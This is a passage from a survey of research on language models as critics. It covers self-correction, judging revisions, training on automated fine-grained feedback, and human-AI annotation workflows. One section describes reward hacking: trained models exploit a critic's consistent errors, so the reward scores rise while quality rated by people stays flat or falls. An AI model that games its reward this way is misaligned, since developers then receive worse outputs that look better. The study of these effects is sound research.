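|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |

After this adjustment, most of the improvement remains for sorting words, arithmetic and matching brackets, but only about a third remains for logical deduction and almost none for tracking objects. The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is therefore out of date for simple tasks like these, though critics still had much more trouble with Olympiad proofs and long agent transcripts.

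Von Recum and colleagues also inserted false steps and invented facts into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. On problems that all nine could solve, the models usually still reached the right answer. They did worse when the error came early, and smaller models did worse than larger ones. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait". When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell.

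Doubt also matters in the experiments in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025). The paper placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. If a model succeeds 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 30% when it is in the model's own answer, its "blind spot" is $1-0.3/0.6=50\%$. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, and was small or absent in reasoning models.

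These models were often able to correct the error but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the inserted errors without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, slightly above the 84.3% it reached in reasoning mode. Tsui attributes the problem to the fine-tuning data, in which example answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction.

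However, many of the inserted errors were easy. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh conversation, in which the text isn't presented as the critic's own, therefore solves a small part of the problem. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

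Reasoning models also rarely change an answer once they have reached one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight of them on five sets of mathematics problems. The models usually kept checking after their first complete answer, and this took up 16.8% to 47.8% of their output tokens. More than 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

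This is compatible with the strong recovery that von Recum and colleagues found. They inserted errors into unfinished reasoning on problems the models could solve. Kang and colleagues counted only changes made after a model's first full answer, which excludes the mistakes it corrected along the way and leaves the ones it had already failed to correct.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models located their own errors more reliably when they wrote their reasoning as separate steps. In running text, they tended to place the error later than it actually occurred, so restarting from that point left the error in place.

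### Grading a critique by its correction

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a good critique should lead to a better answer. An earlier benchmark graded critiques by whether their overall verdict was right. When people read a sample of those critiques, they found that 26% had the right verdict but were low quality. As with DeepSeek's proof checker, a critique can reach the right verdict while making a false complaint.

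RealCritic asks a model to criticise a solution and write a corrected one, and checks only the final answer of the corrected version. It includes eight sets of questions in mathematics and science. About half of the supplied solutions are right, so a critic that changes nothing scores about 50%.

The six models tested, all from 2024, scored between 55.1% and 65.6% when they criticised other models' solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, the only reasoning model among them, did best. But four of the six did better when they answered the same questions from scratch, which suggests that a plausible but wrong solution can mislead the model criticising it. GPT-4o, for example, scored 58.6% from scratch and 55.1% when given a solution to correct.

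When the models criticised their own solutions, o1-mini gained 3.3 points on average and the other five lost between 1.8 and 5.1. On college mathematics, o1-mini rose from 20.1% to 44.1%, but on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 81.8% to 53.8%. Its first score on college mathematics was about half that of the weaker models, so the revision may partly have fixed something other than its reasoning.

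This kind of grading cannot fully separate criticism from problem-solving, because a model can ignore the supplied solution and write its own. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this. A correct critique can also get no credit if the model then makes a mistake in the correction. The score measures finding and fixing errors together. That is what matters to someone who wants a right answer, but a low score doesn't show which step failed.

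### Revisions with and without a user's feedback

Unlike mathematics problems, most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much a user's feedback adds in such conversations. Two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revised faulty responses with and without the feedback.

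They created 2,000 of the faulty responses by planting errors in o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer. One reversed cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one reversed a piece of logic. In an example of a missing detail, a database command that should delete inactive accounts is missing the condition that limits it to those accounts, so it deletes every account. Gemini also wrote the "user feedback", a short, casual message that explained how to fix the fault.

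Another 1,000 cases came from real conversations in which a user had objected to a response. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision resolved the problem described in the feedback. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column below gives the share of comparisons in which it preferred the revision made with feedback, counting only cases where that revision alone resolved the problem.

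| Faults | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge preferred the successful revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

(For the smaller model on planted faults, the detailed results in the paper's appendix are 49.2% and 80.8%, so the gain from feedback is 32 or 35 points.)

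Feedback helped both models on both kinds of fault. In a test on 400 planted faults, vaguer feedback helped less. The smaller model resolved 59.5% when told only that the response was wrong, 65.9% when given a description of the problem, and 80.8% when given an explanation of the solution. Explaining the solution produced the largest gain, so this model often needed help fixing faults as well as finding them.

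A developer who relied on the automated judge would have concluded that feedback was useless or harmful. Across all the real conversations, the judge preferred the larger model's revision made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one made with feedback in 32.5%. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, because both revisions can fix the fault and one may be better in other ways. That reason doesn't apply to the cases in the last column if the labels are right.

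### Do models misjudge what they cannot repair?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose that a model is poor at judging revisions when it cannot fix the fault itself. To test this, they used planted faults that the smaller model had fixed only with feedback, so the revision made with feedback was known to be better. The larger model then chose between the smaller model's revisions with and without feedback. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the same fault without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it needed feedback.

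The gap fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that being unable to repair a fault causes the judge to misjudge it. Some faults are harder to notice, which would make both judging and repairing them harder. The judge was also still right in nearly three quarters of the cases it couldn't repair unaided.

Another of their results suggests that the judge could recognise most of these faults under easier conditions. When it compared o3's original answers with the faulty versions, which differed only in the planted error, it preferred the original about 98% of the time. Even if all its failures were among the 205 faults that the larger model fixed only with feedback, it would have been right on more than three quarters of them. It was right on only 54.6% of them when it compared two revisions of the same responses. The revisions differed in many other ways, which probably distracted the judge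 from the fault.

Style is one of those differences. Revisions made with feedback contained more changes to content and fewer to tone, length and formatting than revisions made without it. The researchers also had the larger model revise its unsuccessful revisions again, with and without feedback. In 123 cases, only the version with feedback fixed the fault, but the judge preferred that version in just 34.2% of them. The judge seems to have favored polish, as automated judges do elsewhere.

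A judge may notice a fault but give it too little weight. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two students' answers in which an automated grader identified the key mistake but still gave too many marks. A better scoring rule might help in such cases, but more knowledge of mathematics would not.

The results on real conversations are less certain than those on planted faults. People checked a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions about whether a revision had resolved the problem. Their agreement with it had a kappa of 0.81 on planted faults but only 0.24 on real ones. Those decisions determine which cases count as judging errors, so the 34% could be misleading. Suppose that 60 of 100 such cases are labelled correctly, and the judge gets half of them right. In the other 40, neither revision handles the fault better, and the judge picks the one made with feedback only 4 times because the other is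 more polished. The result would be 34%, even though the judge was right in half the cases that had a right answer.

The standard for real conversations also favours the revision with feedback. A revision counts as successful if it does what the user asked, but only one of the two versions was produced with access to that request. If the user was mistaken, a model that followed the feedback would be scored as having resolved a problem, and one that left a correct statement alone would be scored as having failed. For planted faults, the feedback was always based on a known error, but the model that wrote it had made the change itself, and real users often give less precise feedback.

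The researchers tried having people choose between the revisions, but the responses were too long and the subjects too varied for reliable judgements, so there is no human score to compare with the judge's. People might therefore also have preferred many of the polished revisions that still contained the fault.

### Blind spots that the writer and critic share

Frontier judges from different companies often made the same errors on preference pairs, so a second model may miss the same errors as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in 92 cases where a specialised judging model had misjudged answers to health questions. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

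Shared blind spots limit what criticism and revision can fix. If the critic misses the same fault as the writer, the revision will probably keep it, and a judge with the same weakness will approve the result. In the earlier example, the critic found half of the faults on average. If those were the easy ones, a second round with the same critic will find few of the others.

A more capable critic can help with some of these faults. On planted faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the smaller model's successful revision 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when the smaller model was the judge. The larger model also resolved more faults without feedback than the smaller one did with it, at 86.3% against 77.9% for planted faults and 70% against 53% for real ones. A better model could therefore have fixed much of what users pointed out without their feedback.

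### Faults that only the user can know about

Even the most capable critic can't find some faults. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe may reply that it should have been vegan. A critic couldn't have found this fault because the request didn't mention the user's diet. By contrast, a capable programmer or model can find the missing condition in the database command from the request alone.

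Despite the title of their paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed most feedback of the first kind, giving the vegan recipe as an example. They kept only the 47.9% of extracted feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Their results therefore mainly concern errors and omissions that a better model might find, and don't show that users' feedback contains information no model could have.

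The two kinds can look alike in a single conversation. If a user objects that the command deletes accounts the company must keep for a year, the command may violate a general legal rule that the model should have known or a company policy it had never seen. Better models should catch more violations of the legal rule, but to learn about the policy, a model has to ask the user or have access to the company's documents.

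## Training models on automated feedback about parts

An automated critic that misses some faults and invents others may still be good enough to train on, if training averages out its mistakes. It is unclear whether models trained on automated feedback about parts end up as good as models trained on human feedback. In image description, models trained on automated feedback have made fewer false statements than a model trained on human corrections, but the two kinds of feedback covered different responses. Only one experiment seems to have kept the texts fixed and changed who marked them. The automated marks worked better, but for training an error detector rather than a model that writes answers.

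Developers usually split a response into small claims or criteria, ask a critic for a simple verdict on each, and combine the verdicts into a score. This is easier for critics than marking spans, which they often do poorly.

### Splitting a description into yes-or-no questions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the human correctors of RLHF-V with openly available models. Their method works like this:

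1. The model in training writes several descriptions of an image from the same prompt and with the same settings, so the descriptions are similar in style and differ mainly in content.
2. A language model splits each description into single factual claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and leaves out opinions.
3. It turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
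4. A labeller model looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no". If "no" is more likely, the claim counts as rejected.
5. The score of a description is minus the number of rejected claims. The researchers pair descriptions that have different scores, keep at most two pairs per prompt, and train the model on them with DPO.

The improved model then writes new descriptions for the next round. There were four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts.

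Step 5 could have used the share of rejected claims instead of their number. If one description makes ten claims and has two rejected, and another makes four and has one rejected, the second wins by number and the first wins by share. Using the number worked better. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, against 83.3% for the share, and the trained model made a false statement in 41.8% of its responses instead of 53.4%. (The agreement figures count a pair as right if the preferred response was at least as good as the other, and they look like the results of a sample of about 30 pairs.)

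Most of the benefit came from splitting the description into parts. In the first version of the paper, Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared this with asking the same labeller to score the whole description. The table shows the share of the trained model's responses that mention an object that isn't in the picture. Before training, the share was 53.6%.

| Labeller | Whole description | Claim by claim |
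|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7 billion parameters | 48.4% | 39.5% |
| OmniLMM, 12 billion | 46.7% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion | 58.4% | 20.6% |

Training on whole-description scores from the largest labeller made the model slightly worse, though the later version of the paper gives 53.1% for this case, about the same as no training. Larger labellers gave better results when they judged single claims.

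### Automated verdicts against human corrections

The next table compares the final models with RLHF-V. The first two columns come from an automatic test for false objects, and the next two come from people who checked 146 responses for any false statement.

| Feedback | False objects, before | After | Any false statement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections (RLHF-V, 13 billion) | 50.5% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 55.5% |
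| Verdicts from a larger model (7 billion) | 54.5% | 10.5% | 67.1% | 44.5% |
| The model's own verdicts (12 billion) | 19.4% | 4.5% | 52.7% | 35.6% |

The relative improvement on false objects is about the same in all three rows, between 76% and 81%. Automated feedback reduced false statements of any kind by about a third, and human corrections reduced them by about a quarter.

The smaller of the two new models also became more accurate than its labeller, which made false statements in 53.4% of its own descriptions. The smaller model therefore did more than copy a stronger one. Checking a claim about a picture is apparently easier than describing the picture correctly, which would also explain how a model can learn from its own judgments.

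But the rows differ in more than the source of the feedback. The starting models were different, and so was the amount of data. Yu, Yao and colleagues had only 1,400 corrected descriptions for RLHF-V, while the automated method could produce up to 32,000 pairs over its four rounds. The human-checked figure for RLHF-V also matches the one in the original paper exactly, so different people may have checked the two sets of responses.

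Yu, Zhang and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training the same model, LLaVA 1.5, separately on each kind of feedback for the same prompts. It mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 28.5% of responses after training on the human corrections, and in 10.1% after training on automated feedback. However, the automated feedback was on LLaVA 1.5's own descriptions, while the human corrections were to descriptions by five other models. Two of those models had written two thirds of the corrected descriptions, and the kinds of error they tended to make were uncorrelated with LLaVA 1.5's, so the human corrections taught LLaVA 1.5 to avoid mistakes that it often didn't make.

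An automated critic can judge new responses from any model after every round of training, which would be very expensive to do with people. This is an advantage of automated feedback, but it isn't evidence that the critic's judgement is as good as a person's. People could also have been paid to correct LLaVA 1.5's descriptions.

### Checking facts against documents

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia to check claims in text that has no image to check them against. The model being trained splits its own answer into sentences and each sentence into single facts. It retrieves passages about each fact and sorts the fact into one of five classes, from correct to wrong, with a middle class for facts that the passages don't settle. It also rates how informative each fact is, from 1 to 5.

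Unlike RLAIF-V, this method keeps the location of each fault. A program finds the words of the answer that match each fact and attaches a reward to the last of them:

$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\,|g(k_{\text{info}})|$$

Here $k_{\text{truth}}$ is the class, $k_{\text{info}}$ is the informativeness rating, $f$ and $g$ turn them into numbers, and $\alpha$ is a weight. $f$ is positive for correct facts and negative for wrong or unverifiable ones. If $f$ is −1 for a wrong fact and $g$ returns the rating, a wrong birthplace rated 4 receives four times the penalty of a wrong detail rated 1.

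A model could avoid every penalty by saying nothing, so each sentence also gets a reward for being informative:

$$r_{\text{info}}=\beta\log\Big(\mu+\max\big(\epsilon,\ \textstyle\sum_i g(k^i_{\text{info}})\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the facts in the sentence, $\beta$ is another weight, and $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ set the lowest possible reward. The logarithm limits the benefit of adding more facts. With $\beta=\mu=1$, a sentence whose ratings add up to 5 gets a reward of 1.79, and one whose ratings add up to 10 gets only 2.40.

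An automatic scorer then checked the trained models' answers. The table gives the results for short biographies, with the average number of facts per answer. The third row shows results for an earlier method that fine-tunes the same Llama model for factual accuracy.

| Model | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Questions answered | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 12.5 | 84% | 0.487 |
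| With fact-level rewards | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% | 0.558 |
| With the earlier method | 5.7 | 4.0 | 99% | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% | 0.467 |
| With fact-level rewards | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% | 0.523 |

Fact-level rewards reduced the number of wrong facts in both models, but Qwen also gave fewer correct ones and answered fewer questions. Some of those refusals may be right, since a model shouldn't write a biography of someone it has no information about. The earlier method raised the score while removing two thirds of both the correct and the wrong facts. By these counts, 58% of Llama's facts were correct before and 59% afterwards. Wen and colleagues didn't train a model on human marks for comparison.

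### From claims to criteria

Critics can also judge each criterion separately. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of responses on about a dozen qualities, one at a time, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He trained a separate preference model for each quality and combined their scores into one reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model by a large margin to one trained on GPT-3.5's overall judgements. The results were almost the same whether he combined the scores using a weighted sum, the median or the lowest score.

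Williams fitted the weights to a set of human preferences. Sycophancy was the only quality with a negative weight, which meant that the responses people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. A developer who notices this can set the weight to zero without collecting new feedback. The same bias would be much harder to see and remove if the feedback were a single overall verdict.

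Rubric rewards, which developers took up widely in 2025 and 2026, use a separate list of criteria for each prompt. A person or a model writes the list, and a judge decides whether the response meets each item. In a simple version, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of the criterion. Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. The rubric gives 3 points for naming a suitable acid, 2 for saying to rinse the kettle afterwards and 1 for saying how long to wait. A response that forgets the rinsing gets $4/6$, or 0.67.

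The rubric reveals the missing step, which a list of the response's own claims would not. But the rubric covers only what its author thought of. If the response also recommends adding bleach, which gives off poisonous gas when mixed with acid, the score is still 0.67. The judge can also be wrong about an item, and adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes.

### What splitting leaves out

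A description that makes no claims gets the best possible score in RLAIF-V, because the labeller has nothing to reject. Yu, Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by discarding pairs in which the preferred description was too short, until the preferred and rejected descriptions differed in length by less than one word on average. This stops the model from learning to write less, but doesn't reward it for mentioning what matters. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, their 12-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4V on trustworthiness, with a win rate of 58.1% (up from 44.7% before training), but its win rate on overall quality was only 28.3% (up from 18.5%).

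A critic that checks one part at a time will miss faults that only appear when the parts are read together. For example, a recipe might use up all the butter in step 2 and call for butter again in step 5, though each step is fine on its own. Similarly, an argument's premises might all be true but not support its conclusion. Splitting the output also removes opinions before the check, so bad advice may go unexamined.

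When the labeller rejects a claim, it doesn't supply the correct one. If it answers "no" to whether the clock reads 11:20, the model doesn't get the right time, whereas a human corrector would write "10:55". The model can learn the right time only if one of its other descriptions happened to include it. Otherwise, the safest behaviour it can learn is to leave the time out.

When Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 to prefer the human-corrected descriptions to its own, 25.7% of its descriptions contained false objects, compared with 10.1% after training on automated pairs. This is not strong evidence that human corrections are of little use, because the corrected texts had started out as other models' descriptions and also differed in style from LLaVA 1.5's. The researchers suspect that the model learned the style. Human corrections of LLaVA 1.5's own descriptions might have worked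 much better.

### Detectors trained without human marks

Developers can also use automated marks to train a critic. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a small model trained to find false sentences in summaries. One version learned from 5,853 summaries labelled by people, and the other from 102,640 labelled by a larger model, which also gave its reasons and the type of error. On new summaries labelled by people, the version trained on human labels reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on false and on correct sentences) of 69.8%, and the version trained on the larger model's labels reached 73.4%.

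The researchers estimate that five machine labels are about as useful as one human label, because training on a quarter of the machine-labelled data gave 71.6%, more than training on the human labels. But half of the data gave 69.4%, slightly less than the human labels, so the estimate is very rough. The two sets of labels also covered different summaries, although this should have favoured the human labels, whose summaries came from the same collections as the test.

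In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-30B to mark errors in the same set of about 200,000 translations from earlier WMT contests. One version learned from human annotators' marks, and the other learned from marks the model had made itself.

To produce those marks, the model wrote 256 lists of errors for each translation. A program compared every list with all the others and kept the one with the highest average overlap:

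$$\text{score}(E)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{E'\in S}u(E,E')$$

$S$ is the set of lists and $u$ measures how much two lists overlap. If most lists mark only "Spanish" in "I don't speak Spanish!" and a few mark the whole sentence, a list that marks only "Spanish" is selected. The researchers then trained the model on the selected lists and repeated the process up to three times.

All the versions in the table used ordinary fine-tuning, and the tests used human marks on translations from the 2024 contest. The first two columns show how well the scores calculated from the marks ranked whole translation systems and single translations. The last two show how well the spans matched.

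| Training | Systems | Single translations | Span overlap | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 | 0.396 |
| Human marks | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.454 |
| Own marks, one round | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.920 | 0.497 |
| Own marks, two rounds | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.939 | 0.560 |
| Own marks, three rounds | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.939 | 0.577 |

After one round, the model's own marks did at least as well as the human marks on every measure, and after two rounds they were clearly better on spans. However, the span overlap figures are biased toward the self-trained versions, because the program used the same measure to choose their training data. The experiment also covers only one base model and three language pairs.

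One explanation is that the human marks were incomplete. On the test translations, people marked about 24,500 errors, the model trained on human marks reported 17,200, and a self-trained model reported 35,600. As in other translation data, some of the extra reports may be errors that people overlooked and others false alarms. The self-trained model's training marks may also have been easier to learn, since a single model's most typical marks are more consistent than those of many annotators. The savings are smaller than they seem, because the project used 48 high-end GPUs for ten weeks, mostly to produce lists of errors.

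There seems to be no published equivalent for a model that writes answers. CH-Wang and colleagues already have most of what a test would need. A critic could mark the same 277 responses their annotators marked, the same model could revise them, and evaluators could compare the two trained models. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that language models make mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers when marking spans, even though they agree with people only moderately. That makes a similar result plausible, but the result would also depend on whether the critic keeps making the same mistakes.

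### Training a model to give feedback on stories

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, September 2026) describes training models to write feedback without any examples of good feedback or of revised stories. But the training did use human judgements. People had rated 1,920 pieces of machine-written feedback on whether they identified the story's biggest problem (priority), were specific to the story, and would improve it if followed (actionability). The researchers trained a small reward model on the ratings for each of these three qualities.

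During training, the model writes eight pieces of feedback on a story. Each piece's score is the average of the three reward scores, and training makes the pieces that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Five people with writing or editing experience then rated how constructive 600 pieces of feedback were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model, Gemma 2 9B, averaged 3.55 and the trained one 3.69. A version trained only on actionability averaged 4.01, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.19. The raters agreed only modestly (an alpha of 0.31). They didn't rate any feedback written by people, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with a human editor.

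None of the three rewards measures whether the feedback is true. A specific, practical suggestion could therefore score well even if it addresses a problem the story doesn't have. Stahl and colleagues note that raters gave the lowest overall score to only 2.8% of the trained model's feedback, but rating quality is not the same as checking for false claims.

### How training exploits a critic's errors

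A critic's consistent errors don't average out, so they change what the model learns. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 80% of true statements about dates and flags only 10% of false statements about causes. The table shows the average effect of including one statement of each kind under two scoring rules. One rule gives each sentence +1 or −1, as in Wu and colleagues, and the other counts rejected claims, as in RLAIF-V.

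| | +1 or −1 per sentence | Minus the number rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True statement about a date | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| False statement about a cause | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Leaving the statement out | 0 | 0 |

Under both rules, the model learns to stop giving dates. The first rule also rewards it for inventing causes, while the second does little to discourage this. An error the critic does not detect would get the full +1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

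In the story experiment, the priority reward, averaged over three collections of stories, rose from 0.67 for the untrained Gemma model to 0.87 after training on all three rewards, but human raters' scores for priority hardly changed, from 4.23 to 4.24. The version trained only on actionability had a lower priority reward (0.83) but a higher human score for priority (4.45). The priority reward was also the least accurate of the three. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.65 for actionability and 0.87 for specificity.

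Other versions got worse as their rewards rose. When Stahl and colleagues trained Gemma on the priority reward alone, that reward reached 0.97 on one collection, but a panel of three language models ranked the trained model's feedback below the untrained model's on two of the three collections. With a Llama model and a prompt that didn't list specific problems to look for, training on all three rewards raised every reward on every collection, but the panel ranked the feedback lower on all three.

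Repeated self-training can have a similar effect. In the table for translation errors, span F1 rose through the third round, while the score for ranking single translations fell from 0.578 to 0.530. Lyu and colleagues found that the model's 256 lists differed less in quality with each round, so choosing one over another made little difference. Choosing the most typical list removes occasional mistakes, but it keeps mistakes that appear in most of the lists, and these go into the next round's training data.

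Developers can correct this kind of error once they know about it. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues used their trained model's own reward to choose the best of 64 descriptions, the chosen ones were 7.7 words shorter than average, because the reward was a sum over tokens that favoured short responses. After they divided the reward by the number of tokens, the chosen descriptions were 3.9 words longer than average. A program can measure length, but human raters were needed to show that a higher priority reward didn't mean better priorities.

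## Dividing the work between people and critics

Even an unreliable critic can help a person who checks its work. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that people and models mark translations together, because neither proved reliable alone. A critic can propose feedback for a person to approve, a person can explain what is wrong and leave the rewriting to a model, or a critic can handle the easy items and pass the hard ones to a person. In experiments so far, people and critics working together have mostly produced more thorough feedback in about the same time. The main danger is that people accept whatever the critic proposes, so that "human" labels repeat its mistakes.

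### The critic proposes and a person decides

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used a critic based on GPT-4 to mark errors in English–German translations. Professional translators then deleted, moved or added marks, changed the severity ratings, and set the overall score themselves.

| | People alone | Critic alone | People revising the critic's marks |
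|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.51 | 1.63 |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | – | 52 seconds |
| Agreement between annotators on the overall score (rank correlation) | 0.38 | – | 0.53 |

With the critic's help, the translators marked more than three times as many errors, but the total is close to what the critic reported alone. The extra marks are an improvement only if they point to real errors that unassisted people miss. That is plausible, since the assisted scores agreed more closely with a separate set of MQM annotations than the unassisted scores did. The higher agreement between annotators is weaker evidence, because two people who start from the same marks tend to give similar scores even if the marks are wrong.

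Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, found the opposite ratio. Their professional translators, who regularly do MQM annotation, marked 2.7 times as many errors as two automated critics, one of which used the same established prompt as the critic in the table. When the translators revised the critics' marks, they kept about half unchanged, altered or deleted the rest, and marked roughly two new errors for every one the critics had reported. How thorough the same kind of critic appears can therefore depend on which annotators it is compared with.

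Revising existing marks took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. The revised marks also agreed better with those of other translators who had gone over their work twice. Some of this benefit comes from taking a second look, whoever made the first marks, since translators who revised their own earlier work marked 30% to 41% more errors.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such feedback leads to better revisions, in a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course. The system, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to check each essay against a list of about 35 requirements. For each requirement, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The assistants could reverse the judgement,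 edit the comment, use one from an earlier semester or write their own. The comment box stayed empty until they chose or wrote a comment.

In one essay, for example, a student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes" where the course required "substitutes in consumption". GPT-4o commented with a general question about the two products, and the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

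The researchers randomly assigned the assistants, with their classes, to work with or without suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. The average essay went from meeting 47% of the requirements to 69% with suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjustment for the first draft and other differences, the suggestions raised the share of requirements met by 5 percentage points, which is about two more requirements, or half a standard deviation. Assistants with suggestions wrote more comments on first drafts (10.5 instead of 6.6 for the first essay, and 15.1 instead of 7.5 for the second), but grading took just as long.

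GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. If it wrongly marked a point as missing, its comment could lead the student to add the expected wording, which would raise the score even though the essay had already made the point. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of its judgements, so this could have happened. The two groups did about equally well on a quiz graded by people who didn't know which feedback each student had received. Lu and colleagues think one revision gave students too little practice with each concept to affect their quiz results.

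### How strict the critic should be

In interviews, the assistants said that GPT-4o tended to be too strict and that they preferred this to leniency. They could check the highlighted sentences and overrule it when it wrongly reported a missing point, but they had little reason to look again when it wrongly accepted a point. Lu and colleagues conclude that a critic whose work people review should report more doubtful faults, even if this causes more false alarms.

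How far to go depends on the reviewer, and OpenAI's formula for code-review comments can be extended to allow for this. A fault that has a probability $p$ of being real is worth reporting when

$$p\,(a-u)\,B>v+(1-p)\,k\,H$$

$B$ is the harm from missing a fault, $v$ is the effort of checking a report, and $H$ is the harm from a false alarm that the reviewer accepts. $a$ is the chance that the reviewer deals with a fault once the critic reports it, $u$ is the chance that the reviewer would have found it without the report, and $k$ is the share of false alarms that the reviewer accepts.

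Suppose a missed fault loses 20 minutes, checking a report takes 1, and accepting a false alarm loses 10. The person deals with 90% of reported faults, would have found 30% of them alone, and accepts 15% of false alarms. The critic should then report anything with at least a 19% chance of being a fault. If the person would have found 80% of the faults alone, the threshold rises to 71%, because they would have found most of the reported faults anyway.

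Riley and colleagues measured how often people leave false alarms uncorrected. In one document per language pair, they mixed real error marks with false ones, which they placed at random where none of three annotators had seen an error and labelled as major errors. On average, translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, but one translator left 78.8% unchanged. With that reviewer, the threshold in the example would rise from 19% to 45%. Developers can identify such reviewers before relying on their work by planting a few false alarms.

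The assistants' complaint about faults the critic missed is harder to confirm. Zouhar and colleagues inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked. Translators working with the critic marked 71% of these faults, compared with 56% for those working alone, so the critic hadn't stopped them from reading the rest of the text. But these faults were obvious; one sentence about postponing a meeting ended with "squirrels are never". A subtly wrong word in an unmarked passage would be much easier to overlook.

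### A person explains and the model rewrites

People can also do the criticising and leave the writing to a model. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, used this arrangement to describe about 4,000 short videos:

1. People label details that are easy to forget, such as camera shake or a change of focus.
2. A model drafts a description from the video and the labels.
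3. A trained annotator writes a critique that says what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the description, and the annotator revises the critique until the result is accurate.
5. A second person checks the critique and the final description, and corrects any remaining errors.

One draft described an aircraft flying from left to right and producing a large cloud. The critique pointed out that the aircraft was moving from right to left and that the cloud was already there, and the model corrected both statements.

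One round of criticism and rewriting was enough in 95% of cases. Describing a video this way took about 15 minutes, as long as untrained crowdworkers took to write a description from scratch, but the descriptions were much more accurate and nearly four times as long (405 words against 110). Annotators still had to write critiques averaging about 220 words per video.

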